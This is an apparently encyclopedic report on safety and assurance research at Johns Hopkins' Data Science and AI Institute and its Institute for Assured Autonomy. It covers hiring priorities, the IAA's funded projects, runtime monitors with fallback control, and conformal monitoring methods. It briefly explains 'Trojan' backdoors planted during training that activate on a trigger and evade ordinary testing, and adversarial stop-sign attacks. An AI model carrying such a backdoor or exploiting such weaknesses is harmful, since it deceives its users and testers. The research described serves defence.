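# Trustworthy, Safe and Assured AI Research at the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute

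## What the institute is and what its official documents say about safety

The Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (DSAI) is a research institute of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, Maryland. It belongs to the university's Whiting School of Engineering but draws its members from across the university. Its task is to expand research in data science, machine learning and artificial intelligence (AI), and to apply the methods in other fields, including medicine, public health, the humanities and national security. Work on safe and trustworthy AI is part of that task. The university listed the safety of autonomous systems and the governance of AI among seven research priorities in its adverts for new professors for the 2025–26 academic year.

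### Founding and leadership

The university announced its plans for the institute on 3 August 2023. The executive search firm Isaacson, Miller wrote in its recruitment notice for the directorship, *Founding Director, Data Science Institute*, that the institute fulfils one of the ten goals in the university's strategic plan, "Ten for One": to create the leading academic hub for data science and AI. The name took some months to settle. The Daily Record still called the planned institute the "Data Science and Translation Institute" in *New Johns Hopkins institute aims to make Baltimore an AI hub* (2024). "Translation" is the academic word for turning research into practical use.

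Two professors first led the institute as interim co-directors: K.T. Ramesh, a mechanical engineer and the university's senior adviser on AI, and Rama Chellappa, a specialist in computer vision. After an international search, the university chose the computer scientist Mark Dredze as the first permanent director, starting 1 November 2025. Dredze had been on the faculty since 2009 and had served as the institute's interim deputy director. The local news site Baltimore Fishbowl described his field as the computer analysis of language for public health and medicine. In 2011 he led work on using Twitter posts to forecast the spread of flu, and in 2023 he published a study of chatbots as a source of medical information for patients. His record is in applied AI, with some work on misuse, including a 2018 study of foreign actors who exploited the American debate over vaccines.

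### Size

Sources give two different hiring targets. The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, reported in late 2023 that the university would hire 110 people: 80 in the engineering school and 30 Bloomberg Distinguished Professors, scholars who hold posts in two or more schools, divisions or departments. MICUA (2024), the association of Maryland's independent colleges, repeated the breakdown of 80 and 30 the following April. Job adverts from autumn 2024 onwards give a total of 150.

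The Isaacson, Miller notice accounts for the difference between the two totals, 110 and 150. The 80 engineering posts belong to three departments (computer science, applied mathematics and statistics, and electrical and computer engineering), each of which is to double in size over five years. The Whiting School planned another 40 posts in its other departments, in bioengineering, energy and the environment. Together with the 30 Bloomberg professorships, these make up the 150 posts in the school's whole expansion. The total of 110 leaves out the 40 posts in other departments.

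It has since become harder to tell the institute's own posts from the rest of the expansion. In 2025 the departments of mechanical engineering and of civil and systems engineering, neither of which was among the original three, also advertised posts tied to DSAI. The institute may well end up with more than 80 new engineering professors, or it may have spread the 80 across more departments than the university first planned.

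DSAI already had more than 150 affiliated faculty members across Johns Hopkins in the summer of 2025, before 22 more arrived that August. This figure happens to match one given earlier, but it is unrelated to the hiring target, since it mostly counts people with existing posts elsewhere in the university. Baltimore Fishbowl reported in autumn 2025 that the university had filled nearly half of the 80 places in the target.

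The university also plans to hire 30 research engineers and build a two-building complex of about half a million square feet, which it hopes to finish by 2029. University representatives declined to tell The Baltimore Banner how much money was going into the institute or where it came from, though the vice provost for research, Denis Wirtz, acknowledged a large anonymous gift. Without a published budget, outsiders cannot work out what share of the investment goes to safety.

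### The terms researchers use

"Trustworthy AI" is an umbrella for several properties that researchers can study separately. A system may have one and lack another.

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs change or someone tampers with them. A phone that still recognises its owner's face in dim light or behind new glasses is robust in this sense. A common threat to robustness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. This happens, for example, when a spam filter built on junk mail from five years ago is used on today's mail.

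An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. A familiar example is a weather forecast that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. The estimate is good if it rains on about seven in ten of the days with that forecast, even though the other three are dry.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats or serves groups of people. A telephone menu is unfair if it reliably recognizes speech in one regional accent but callers with another have to keep repeating themselves, whatever its average accuracy.

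Interpretability is the study of why a model gives the outputs it does, in terms people can check. Suppose a photo app correctly identifies pictures of dogs. An interpretability researcher might find that the app responds mainly to leads and collars and only slightly to the animals, which would explain why it later labels a photo of a handbag strap "dog".

Assurance draws on all of the properties above but differs from them. It is evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the evidence, since a sound case for a delivery drone in daylight and light wind does not support any conclusion about the same drone at night in a storm.

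Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and follow the norms people intend.

Individual researchers often combine several of these. For example, Anqi Liu, a DSAI member in computer science, works on algorithms that stay robust as data and environments change, provide "accurate and honest uncertainty estimates", and take account of human preferences and values, according to a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences (*Anqi Liu*).

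### From general remarks to named priorities

In 2023 the institute's leaders spoke about risk in general terms. Fore and Suarez (2023), in *While some schools regret how ChatGPT and A.I. infiltrated education*, quoted Ramesh on the need to build thinking about transparency, equity and consequences into the early stages of development. Ramesh told The Baltimore Banner that the university cared about "doing things right, rather than doing things fast", and that managing risk was part of this. These were remarks to reporters by interim directors and did not commit anyone to a research programme. The Isaacson, Miller notice for the permanent post is a better guide to what the university wanted at that stage. It expresses the hope that the institute will supply "trusted" information for the benefit of society, but does not use the words "safety" or "ethics". The qualities sought in a director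 are research excellence, management experience and the ability to raise resources.

A year later, the computer science department's recruitment was just as general. *Tenured/Tenure-Track Faculty Positions*, the department's advert for 2024–25, had one track for data science and AI and another for the rest of computer science, with no research themes named in either.

Johns Hopkins University's *Tenure-Track Faculty*, the same department's advert for 2025–26, was far more specific. It listed seven research clusters that cut across departments. Five concern methods and applications: the foundations of machine learning, data science and AI; interactive and embodied AI, which includes robots and other systems that act in the physical world; health and medicine; scientific discovery; and the use of AI to develop engineered systems. The other two, "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems" and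 "People, Policy, Governance, and Ethics of AI", relate to safety.

The department of applied mathematics and statistics used nearly the same list in an advert on the careers board of AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers. The advert called the items "DSAI clusters", which ties them to the institute and not just to the engineering school, and expected each successful candidate to support at least one. Two names differ. "Interactive and Embodied AI" became "Embodied AI Systems", which drops the interaction between people and machines. "AI for the development of Engineered Systems" became "Engineered AI systems", which, read literally, means building AI systems rather than using AI to design things like bridges or engines. The two clusters that bear on safety have identical names in both adverts, so the differences probably reflect loose drafting rather than a dispute about safety.

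The cluster name "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems" joins two concerns that engineers usually separate. Security means protecting against deliberate harm, such as when an attacker feeds false signals to a vehicle's sensors, while safety means avoiding unintended harm, such as when the vehicle misjudges a wet road. An autonomous system is a machine that acts without a person steering it from moment to moment, typically a car, drone or robot. The term could also cover software agents built on language models, which carry out long tasks unsupervised, but the university attached no descriptions to the cluster names, so this is unclear.

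"People, Policy, Governance, and Ethics of AI" covers who sets the rules for AI systems, who is accountable for them, and how the systems affect people. A lawyer, political scientist or philosopher could work in it without testing a model. The word "alignment" does not appear in either cluster's name or advert, although the university has given the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield a chair with "AI Alignment and Governance" in its title.

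The computer science department went further on policy by giving it a separate track in its 2025–26 hiring search. The other three tracks were machine learning systems, AI for science, and all other areas of data science and AI. The seven clusters were in this last track. One of them partly covered policy, and the safety of autonomous systems appeared only in this track. The separate policy track is a fairly strong sign that the department wanted to hire policy scholars, and the previous year's advert had nothing like it. No advert for 2026–27 has come to light, so it is unclear whether the clusters and the policy track continued into a second hiring season.

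Other engineering departments wrote their own descriptions and left the clusters out. Johns Hopkins University's *Mechanical Engineering DSAI Tenure-track or Tenured Faculty* is the most explicit about trustworthiness, with two of its thirteen suggested research topics directly concerning it. One is the foundations of "trustworthy, robust, and interpretable AI for engineering decision-making". The other covers uncertainty quantification, decisions that account for risk, and verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. In Johns Hopkins University's *tenure track faculty position in data science and artificial intelligence*, the civil and systems engineering department asked for work that could lead to "sustainable, resilient, and autonomous systems" and mentioned uncertainty quantification as an existing strength.

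Johns Hopkins University's *tenure track positions in electrical computer engineering at all ranks* emphasizes security and includes hardware security and network security among the preferred areas. The advert also lists "societal safety" as a possible application, between national security and materials design. The phrase is part of the institute's standard vocabulary, since Baltimore Fishbowl included it in a similar list when reporting the university's goals. It refers to using AI to keep society safe rather than making the AI itself safe.

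Adverts like these are good evidence of declared priorities, because they commit a department, at least loosely, to the kind of person it will interview. They are less useful for predicting the hiring and research that follow. Neither of the two departments that listed the clusters assigned a number of posts to any of them, so one cluster might receive a dozen professors and another none. The adverts also contain no budgets or research results. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, the 22 people who arrived in August 2025 work on subjects from medical image analysis and robotics to large language models and quantum mechanics. Safety is not among the examples, but this is little guide to later hiring, because the university had recruited the group before it published the adverts with the clusters.

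The institute also hires younger researchers directly. It announced its first postdoctoral fellows in August 2025, and for the next intake it offered three two-year places starting in summer or autumn 2026. The institute advertised these in Johns Hopkins University's *Postdoctoral Fellowship*, posted in January 2026 on a jobs board for philosophers. It invited work on the foundations of AI and on its applications in areas including "policy, governance, democracy, and ethics". Applicants had to name two or three DSAI faculty members as possible mentors, so the research a fellow can do depends on who has already joined. Here too, the institute gives governance more attention than technical safety, which the advert does not mention.

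### A director for safety and assurance

One sign that safety has a place in the management of the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute is James Bellingham's title. In a social media post on 31 October 2025 congratulating him on a new book, the institute called him its "Director of Research, Safety and Assurance". Bellingham is a marine roboticist known for his work on small autonomous underwater vehicles. He is also executive director of the Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA), which the Whiting School and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) run jointly, according to APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*.

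The evidence for the DSAI title is weak. The post survives in a copy on another website, mentions the title only in passing, and gives no duties, staff or budget. The comma in the title also leaves it unclear whether Bellingham directs all research together with safety and assurance, or only research on those two subjects. Dredze took over as director the day after the post and was to assemble a core leadership team in the following months, so the title dates from the end of the interim period.

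Bellingham held the DSAI role in October 2025, but whether he still holds it is unconfirmed. Wikipedia's *Draft:James Bellingham (roboticist)*, still awaiting review in March 2026, gives the DSAI title in the present tense, but its writer may have copied an older page. Johns Hopkins University's *How Are Marine Robots Shaping Our Future?*, the notice for a public talk on 3 March 2026, introduces him as head of the IAA and doesn't mention DSAI. The omission proves little, because a short speaker's biography has room for one title.

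In a March 2024 press release from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Bellingham described his colleagues as leaders in the "safety and assurance of emerging technologies" and gave medical devices, self-driving cars and transportation systems as examples. A malfunction in any of these can injure someone, and engineers were certifying such machines long before they used machine learning.

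## Assurance of autonomous systems with the Applied Physics Laboratory

Before machine learning, engineers could certify a machine partly because they could foresee most of what it would do. Designers met with specialists in the field and listed nearly everything that might go wrong. They built the machine to avoid those failures, tested it in conditions close to real use, and restricted where people could use it if a fault remained. Wang and Englander describe this process in *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance* and explain why it works badly for systems that learn. The report is an unfinished survey from about 2021 for managers at the Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA), policymakers and engineers.

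Autonomous systems are hard to assure partly because of where they operate. An aircraft's autopilot deals with runways and open air, but a self-driving car has to cope with city streets, where experts cannot list every hazard. Learning algorithms also search a vast range of possible solutions and may find one that their designers never considered, and the finished model is often too complex for anyone to follow. Some models keep changing after release, and several systems acting together can behave in ways that are very hard to predict.

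Engineers can no longer list every failure of an autonomous system in advance, so the IAA's teams looked for other grounds for confidence. According to the IAA's project records, they simulated unusual conditions, built tools to monitor a system while it runs, tried to prove mathematically that a system would stay within safe limits, and studied what rules should govern its use.

Such evidence matters more as machines make more decisions for themselves. Lanier Watkins, a cybersecurity researcher at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes autonomy as a scale. At level one a person intervenes directly, and at level four the machine creates and approves its own rules. In 2022, APL quoted him asking how anyone could be sure that a level-four machine was really working on its user's behalf. He was then chairing a new international conference on assured autonomy, which had begun in 2019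 as an internal Johns Hopkins meeting.

### Three pillars and the case of drones

The IAA divides its work into three "pillars": technology, ecosystem, and policy and governance. LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) introduce them in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* with a story about a Baltimore police officer in 2035 whose family gets its shopping by drone, and ask what would happen if the drone mistook the children's room window for the porch.

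That mistake belongs under technology, which covers whether a system works reliably and withstands attack. The drone's software might misread the scene on its own, or someone might trick it into doing so. LaPointe and colleagues give the example of small alterations to a stop sign that cause a vehicle's software to misread it.

Even a drone that identifies objects correctly can collide with another drone. The IAA uses the word "ecosystem" for the people, older machines and other autonomous systems around a device, and such collisions are an ecosystem problem. In 2021 Johns Hopkins APL cited a federal estimate that more than two million drones would be flying in American airspace by 2024. Watkins and Louis Whitcomb, of the Whiting School, led an IAA project on managing drone traffic below 400 feet, in airspace outside air traffic control. Their team worked on algorithms that plan flights,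 steer drones around obstacles and identify rogue aircraft. Because the traffic management system would itself be autonomous, the team also had to show that it was safe, and planned to do so in simulation.

On policy and governance, the drone project was to end with recommendations for policy and safety standards, but the clearest example of influence on regulation comes from other work at APL. Johns Hopkins APL (2026) credits its analysts with one of the most important elements of a Federal Aviation Administration proposal to let drones fly beyond their operators' sight. The analysts had run hundreds of thousands of simulations over roughly seven years. They probably started before the IAA chose its first projects, so this is better evidence of APL's influence on policy than of the IAA grant's results.

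### The money and the first ten projects

The idea for the IAA came from Anton Dahbura, a computer scientist at the Whiting School, and John Forte, a former APL executive, according to APL's *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation’s AI and Autonomous Systems*. The university president's office committed $30 million. Dahbura and Cara LaPointe of APL co-directed the institute and kept those posts when James Bellingham became executive director in 2021.

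After a university-wide call for proposals, the IAA chose ten two-year projects starting in early 2020. They shared $6.5 million, an average of $650,000 each and a little over a fifth of the $30 million. The IAA also planned large demonstrations in driverless vehicles, safe cities and health care, but did not break down the rest of the money in its announcements. Every project paired Whiting School researchers with APL researchers. Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society*, from April 2021, describes each team's goals.

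Two projects dealt with road traffic. One combined simulations of traffic in a Baltimore community with surveys of public opinion, to find driverless-car policies that residents would accept. The other, called RADICS, concerned AI that controls traffic on a highway network. A separate program monitors the AI and estimates the risk that it will fail. If the monitor detects or predicts a failure, it hands control to a conventional system until the danger has passed. This design makes it unnecessary to prove that the AI is always right, but the monitor must detect trouble in time and the conventional system must cope once it takes over.

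Chien-Ming Huang and I-Jeng Wang studied robots that move among people in places such as offices and hospitals. Such a robot has to predict where people will walk, and it should respect social boundaries as well as physical ones. For example, a robot that passes between two people talking on a hospital ward may be unwelcome even if it touches neither of them. The team planned to measure the robot's effects on pedestrians and its compliance with social norms, along with its own performance.

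APL's 2020 announcement listed the safety of surgical systems among the expected benefits, but no project dealt only with surgery. The closest was Raman Arora and Ryan Gardner's work on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A system that learns to get the best average result may accept a small chance of disaster, which would be intolerable in an operating theatre. Arora and Gardner wanted to build human attitudes to risk into the learning process and to train the system in a game against an adversary. Their examples were a robot assisting in surgery and a vehicle moving among people.

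Philippe Burlina and Yinzhi Cao worked on bias and privacy in medical AI. To reduce bias, they extended generative adversarial networks, in which one model creates artificial images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The artificial images would represent patient groups that are scarce in the existing data, to improve diagnosis for those groups. To protect privacy, the team looked for ways to remove sensitive information from a dataset without making the data useless.

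Burlina and Cao also joined Alan Yuille in a project on attacks against image recognition. They studied what happens when something covers part of an object, whether an attacker put it there or not. They aimed to find weaknesses in existing systems and make those systems more resilient.

The other three projects produced general tools. Mark Dredze, now director of the Data Science and AI Institute (DSAI), and Anna Buczak of APL explored how to explain a model's decisions by finding which inputs caused them, writing rules that account for them, and selecting pieces of text that justify them. Marin Kobilarov and Paul Stankiewicz compared successive versions of the software in autonomous systems, since an update that improves average performance can also introduce a new kind of failure. Kobilarov also worked with Aurora Schmidt and Greg Hager on VALUES, which combined machine learning, physics-based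 models and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour.

LaPointe and colleagues place five of the ten projects under technology, two under ecosystem, and three under policy and governance. This grouping makes the portfolio look more focused on policy than it was, because only one of the three policy projects, on driverless cars, was mainly about policy. The other two, on medical AI and on robots among people, were mostly engineering.

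It is harder to establish what the teams delivered, because the announcements describe aims and link no publications to the projects, although the IAA planned a public event in 2021 to report its findings. By April 2021 the RADICS team had built its simulated highway network. The most likely publication from the drone project is *Assuring Autonomous UAS Traffic Management Systems Using Explainable, Fuzzy Logic, Black Box Monitoring*, an August 2021 conference paper by Hamilton, Watkins and colleagues. "Black box" monitoring judges a system without access to its inner workings. Fuzzy logic works with degrees, so a monitor can rate a situation as fairly risky instead of simply safe or unsafe. The paper's subject, its date and Watkins's name fit the project, but the paper's catalogue record does not mention the IAA.

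A 2020 paper by Ivan Papusha and others may also have come from VALUES, since one of its authors, A. Schmidt, appears to be the project's Aurora Schmidt. Wang and Englander cite the paper as progress in the formal verification of neural networks. Its title indicates that it is about adjusting a network to guarantee its performance on a finite set of examples. This guarantee is much narrower than what VALUES was aiming for, since the project was meant to assure vehicles in situations their designers had not anticipated.

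### Challenge Grants and recent activity

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA) later funded a further set of projects, called Challenge Grants. In February 2025 it described one, led by Ariel Greenberg and Chien-Ming Huang, on how an artificial agent could act with "prosocial intent", meaning for the good of other people. The team was designing policies for when such an agent should intervene on ethical grounds. For instance, a hospital delivery robot might come across a patient who has fallen. Stopping to help would mean abandoning its assigned task, and a robot that stopped too readily would be a nuisance or even a danger.

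Huang's earlier navigation project was about how a robot could do its job without disturbing the people around it. The new project extends that work to when the robot should put the job aside for their sake. Of the IAA's known projects, it comes closest to the question of how a machine should act on human values, though it deals with machines working alongside people, not frontier models in particular.

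In May 2025 the IAA announced that its Challenge Grant teams had "tackled existential challenges related to assurance and autonomy". "Existential" here probably means fundamental to the field, not threatening to humanity's survival, as some writers on AI use the word. The announcement does not include the size of the grants or their results.

The IAA's other activity in 2025 was mostly talks and meetings. It held seminars with the Berman Institute, the university's centre for bioethics, on regulating AI and on measuring whether AI is responsible. They also hosted a meeting of universities on ethical AI. In the autumn the IAA ran talks on hospital safety and on using robots to care for older people, and an afternoon of five-minute presentations by graduate students.

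There is less evidence of the IAA's activity in 2026. Bellingham still appeared as its head at his public talk in March, but there is no sign of a new round of grants. The IAA may still be funding research, since a grant can run for a year or more before anyone announces it.

### The relation between the IAA and DSAI

It is unclear from public sources whether the IAA is now part of DSAI, affiliated with it or separate. When DSAI was new, Fortune named the IAA as one of the university's existing AI initiatives, which suggests the two were separate then. Since then, they have had several people in common. Bellingham held posts at both in October 2025. Dredze, DSAI's director, once led an IAA project, and Anqi Liu, a DSAI member, gave an IAA seminar in November 2025 on making decisions under distribution shift.

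The IAA seems to have remained distinct from the newer institute. It was still running seminars under its own name in November 2025, and Johns Hopkins University's *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*, the programme of a workshop held that December, lists Bellingham as the IAA's executive director.

A small piece of evidence on the other side is that Johns Hopkins APL, in a review of its university partnerships in 2025, names DSAI among the centres it works with but omits the IAA, which it helps to run. APL names only three of more than a dozen centres, so the omission may mean nothing. On balance, the IAA looks like a separate institute that shares staff and interests with DSAI, but a formal affiliation is possible.

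### APL's own research and its links with the engineering school

APL's Intelligent Systems Center also has its own research programme on robust AI. Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient Artificial Intelligence* describes three lines of work, the first of which concerns weaknesses in AI models, including bias and "Trojans". A Trojan is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain sticker on a road sign, and then produces the output the attacker wants. Ordinary testing can easily miss this because a tester who does not know the trigger sees nothing wrong.

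Another line of work is reinforcement learning for unpredictable conditions. APL's researchers want a system to recognise when it is uncertain, adapt when conditions change, and weigh risks when its objectives conflict. In a third line of work, the center tests new kinds of AI, including generative AI and systems that keep learning after release, and researches how to design good tests.

APL describes this work as a "close collaboration" with experts from the IAA. The connection is partly administrative, since the same center oversees APL's share of the IAA. The IAA's image-recognition project and Arora and Gardner's work on risk have obvious counterparts in the center's research, but APL does not name any current project that the center and the IAA run together.

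Bellingham's posts are the clearest case of a joint appointment. When he joined in 2021, he became a research professor of mechanical engineering at the Whiting School and a senior adviser in APL's Asymmetric Operations Sector, which deals with unconventional threats. Later that year he became a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*. These posts do not amount to a joint recruitment programme. The two institutions have much stronger ties in teaching. APL hosts 14 of the Whiting School's 23 part-time and online programmes for working engineers, and an APL researcher co-chairs the data science programme.

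The Whiting School and APL also fund research together through SURPASS, a grant programme they launched in 2022. Johns Hopkins APL's *SURPASS Projects Tackle the ‘Beyond Possible’* (2026) announced three winners in August 2026. The projects concern the shortage of organs for transplant, new ways of harvesting hydrogen, and flight in very low Earth orbit, and none is about making AI safe. In an earlier round, Johns Hopkins APL (2024) reported four winners, including a project on glasses to restore sight to people with incurable vision loss. SURPASS shows that the school and the laboratory can fund ambitious joint research, but its grants do little to continue the IAA's first portfolio.

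### The national AI safety consortium

In early 2024 APL joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations that the Department of Commerce set up to develop standards and tests for AI. The IAA led the university's part in it. APL expected to contribute its experience of assurance and risk management, and its chief AI engineer, Jane Pinelis, hoped the work would guide policy. APL has not announced a standard or test that came out of its membership.

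President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear what the consortium has done since then or whether Johns Hopkins still takes part.

### What APL's defence work adds and what it may limit

Much of APL's work is for the armed forces and security agencies, which have to assume that an enemy will try to make their systems fail. Its researchers therefore have a practical reason to look for weaknesses that a company testing a delivery robot might overlook. Wang and Englander point out that natural conditions can produce errors similar to those an attacker causes, so tests against deliberate attack can also expose ordinary faults. For example, a patch of snow on a sign may make a camera misread it as easily as a sticker would.

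APL also builds the kinds of systems that need this testing. Its news list, *Audio Articles*, includes a September 2025 demonstration with Microsoft in which an AI agent used language models to coordinate a team of different robots. An October 2025 item announces a laboratory that uses language models in military wargames. Researchers with access to such projects could see how AI fails in complicated settings, which is hard to learn from a standard benchmark.

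The obvious drawback of working with APL is secrecy. APL offers classified research and training to some Johns Hopkins students, and a researcher who finds a flaw in a military system may be unable to publish it. Secrecy harms assurance more than it harms many other fields, because outsiders cannot check a safety argument without seeing the evidence. APL says it also regularly releases datasets, benchmarks and testing tools to the public. The classified work it describes in its account of university partnerships concerns space and national security, so there is no direct evidence that secrecy has held back the IAA's research.

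Defence priorities might also influence which problems researchers choose. APL's AI news from the year to May 2026 is mostly about using AI, for example to design materials or run experiments, and seldom about whether it is reliable. News items are a poor measure of research, though, and the IAA's first ten projects dealt mainly with roads, hospitals and civilian airspace, even though an APL researcher helped to lead every one. The university paid for those projects, so the teams did not need a military sponsor. The IAA has not made clear who has paid for its research since those projects ended in 2022, and relying more on APL's government clients could shift its work towards defence.

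## What the technical papers test and find

Papers by researchers with ties to the IAA or DSAI are a better source of results than the IAA's announcements. These researchers include Anqi Liu and Mathias Unberath, who works on AI for medical imaging and surgery and often writes with Nathan Drenkow of APL. On his website, Unberath describes himself as DSAI's research director for "Interactive and Embodied AI", which is also the name of one of the seven clusters in the 2025–26 hiring adverts, so at least one cluster has a director.

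On the papers below, these researchers list the university, its computer science department or APL as their affiliation, never DSAI or the IAA, so it makes sense to treat the papers as the researchers' own work rather than the output of an institute programme.

### Conformal prediction

Much of Liu's recent work uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's single answer into a range that contains the true value at a stated rate. It works with any model because it needs only a record of the model's past errors.

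Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay, and it wants ranges that contain the true length of stay for 80 per cent of patients. The hospital takes nine past patients whose data were not used to build the model, and scores each prediction by its error in days. The errors are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Adding the new patient makes ten people, and 80 per cent of ten is eight, so the hospital uses the eighth smallest error, 8 days, as its threshold. The range then includes every length of stay within 8 days of the prediction, so if the model predicts 12 days, the range is 4 to 20.

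This works because, if the new patient resembles the earlier ones, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the truth. Formally, the earlier and new data must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are. The 80 per cent is an average across patients, so the ranges might contain the truth for nearly all young patients but for far fewer elderly ones.

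Suppose a second hospital adopts the model. The two patients with errors of 8 and 9 days were both over 80, and people over 80 are three times as common at this hospital. The old record therefore makes the model look more accurate than it will be there, but the hospital can correct for this by counting each of those two patients three times. The other seven patients and the new patient, who is under 80, count once each, so the total weight is 14.

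| Error in days | Running share, equal weights | Running share, new weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7/10 | 7/14 |
| 8 | 8/10 | 10/14 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 13/14 |
| New patient (unknown) | 10/10 | 14/14 |

With the new weights, a threshold of 8 days accounts for only 10/14 of the total weight, or 71 per cent. The share first passes 80 per cent at 9 days, where it is 13/14, or 93 per cent. The threshold therefore rises to 9 days, and the range for a prediction of 12 days widens to 3 to 21 days.

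This correction has limits. If the new patient came from a group four times as common at the second hospital, the nine old patients would make up only 13/17 of the weight, or 76 per cent. No threshold would reach 80 per cent, so the method would have to allow every possible length of stay, which is correct but useless. The hospital also has to know how much more common each group is. And weighting corrects only for a covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but the link between a patient's characteristics and length of stay does not. If the second hospital sends similar patients home earlier, which researchers call a concept shift, the old errors are a poor guide however the hospital weights them.

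### Monitoring a model in use

In practice the second hospital would have to estimate the change in its patients while using the model, and notice if the estimate was wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this. All four authors, including Liu and the medical AI researcher Suchi Saria, work in the Johns Hopkins computer science department.

One example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital begins to see more young adults, the predictions should stay good and an alarm would waste time, because the model's data included many young people and their risk is easier to predict. But a much older group of patients, or a new microbe that is unusually severe in children, could make the predictions unsafe.

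WATCH converts each new error into a number between 0 and 1, equal to the weighted share of cases with errors at least as large. If the weights are right and nothing else has changed, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of very small numbers means that the errors are larger than they should be. To add up the evidence, the program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the even spread. When the spread is even, the bets make no profit on average, and an alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off falsely.

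A second monitor tracks only the inputs, such as the patients' ages. When it detects a change, the program starts estimating new weights. If the main alarm still goes off, the patients have probably changed too much for weighting to help. If the main alarm goes off when the input monitor has detected no change, a concept shift, such as the new microbe, is the more likely cause.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on public datasets to which they added shifts. In a test on data about Americans' medical spending, they fed the model 3,000 cases in sequence and made a harmless change after the 500th. The standard, unweighted version of the method raised needless alarms. WATCH adapted, gave narrower ranges that still met the 90 per cent target, and raised no alarm. In a test on small photographs, it did not raise an alarm for mild or moderate changes in brightness, but did at the most severe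 level.

The team also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift. On the medical spending data, WATCH needed 116 cases on average, against 537 for an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the model's failures directly. On data about superconducting materials, the figures were 173 and 803. The unweighted method was just as fast as WATCH, so weighting reduces needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection. WATCH's lead over the Podkopaev and Ramdas method shrank when the researchers accepted a weaker limit on false alarms. On bicycle-hire data it disappeared, with 156 cases for WATCH and 154 for the fastest version of the older method.

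Earlier versions of the paper contained a mistake in the main theorem. The researchers found it during revision, after using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The theorem also requires that a new case not depend on the order of the cases before it, though it may depend on which cases they were. The researchers showed that without this condition, the theorem can fail with as few as three observations. The condition holds automatically for the kind of shift in the experiments, so the experimental results stand.

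WATCH needs the true answer for each case, which in medicine may take days or longer to arrive. Its limit on false alarms also assumes correct weights, but the program can only estimate them. Prinster and colleagues leave to future work both trials in real hospitals and versions for AI agents and large general-purpose models.

### Limiting how far a new system departs from an old one

The weights are much easier to find when the AI system causes the shift by changing its own behaviour, because its developers can calculate how likely each action is under the old and new systems. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to decide how far a new system may safely depart from an old one. Prinster, Liu and Saria wrote the paper with researchers from New York University and the biotechnology company Genentech, where Prinster is also affiliated.

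The method starts with a safe policy, a rule for choosing actions that already keeps violations below the user's limit, and a record of what happened under it. The developers then train a new policy to perform better, and the method caps how many times more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy did. Suppose the cap is 5 and the safe policy chose an action 1 per cent of the time. If the new policy would choose it 30 per cent of the time, the method lowers that to 5 per cent, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The final probability is proportional to min(π_new, β × π_safe), where β is the cap.

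To choose β, the program starts with a very low value, which keeps the system close to the safe policy, and raises it in steps. At each step, it reweights the old record to estimate how often the capped policy would break the rules. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit.

Prinster and colleagues ran one test in which a program chose which data to learn from, and some choices broke an artificial rule. The method kept violations to the 20 per cent limit on three datasets. In some cases the program also learned more accurately than it did without the limit, probably because it wasted fewer choices.

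The team also had a small, 14-million-parameter language model propose sequences in a puzzle that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon invalid. The cap kept that share under control, and it slightly improved the results when the limit was above 60 per cent. Allowing that many invalid proposals is harmless in a simulation but would be unacceptable where each one could injure someone.

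In a third test, the closest to the chatbots people use, the team used answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, had given to medical questions. Other researchers had already split these answers into separate claims and checked them against reference answers. A related method then removed low-confidence claims. It kept the share of false claims at or below every limit the team tried, and retained at least as many true claims as rival methods. The method filtered text that a model had already written, so this test did not assess the cap on an agent's behaviour.

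The guarantee for the cap is again an average across cases, which Prinster and colleagues acknowledge is less informative about any single decision. The guarantee also assumes that the situations the system meets stay the same, so developers may need to recalibrate the cap if users start asking a different kind of question. The proof relies on exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. Developers must also already have a policy that is safe enough, which may be the hardest requirement to meet for a new kind of system.

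### Robustness and image quality

Conformal methods learn from errors a model has already made, whereas Drenkow and Unberath wanted to know in advance which images would cause errors. Engineers have long had programs that score image quality, but they tune these programs to match human opinion. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tests whether the scores also predict when an image classifier will be right.

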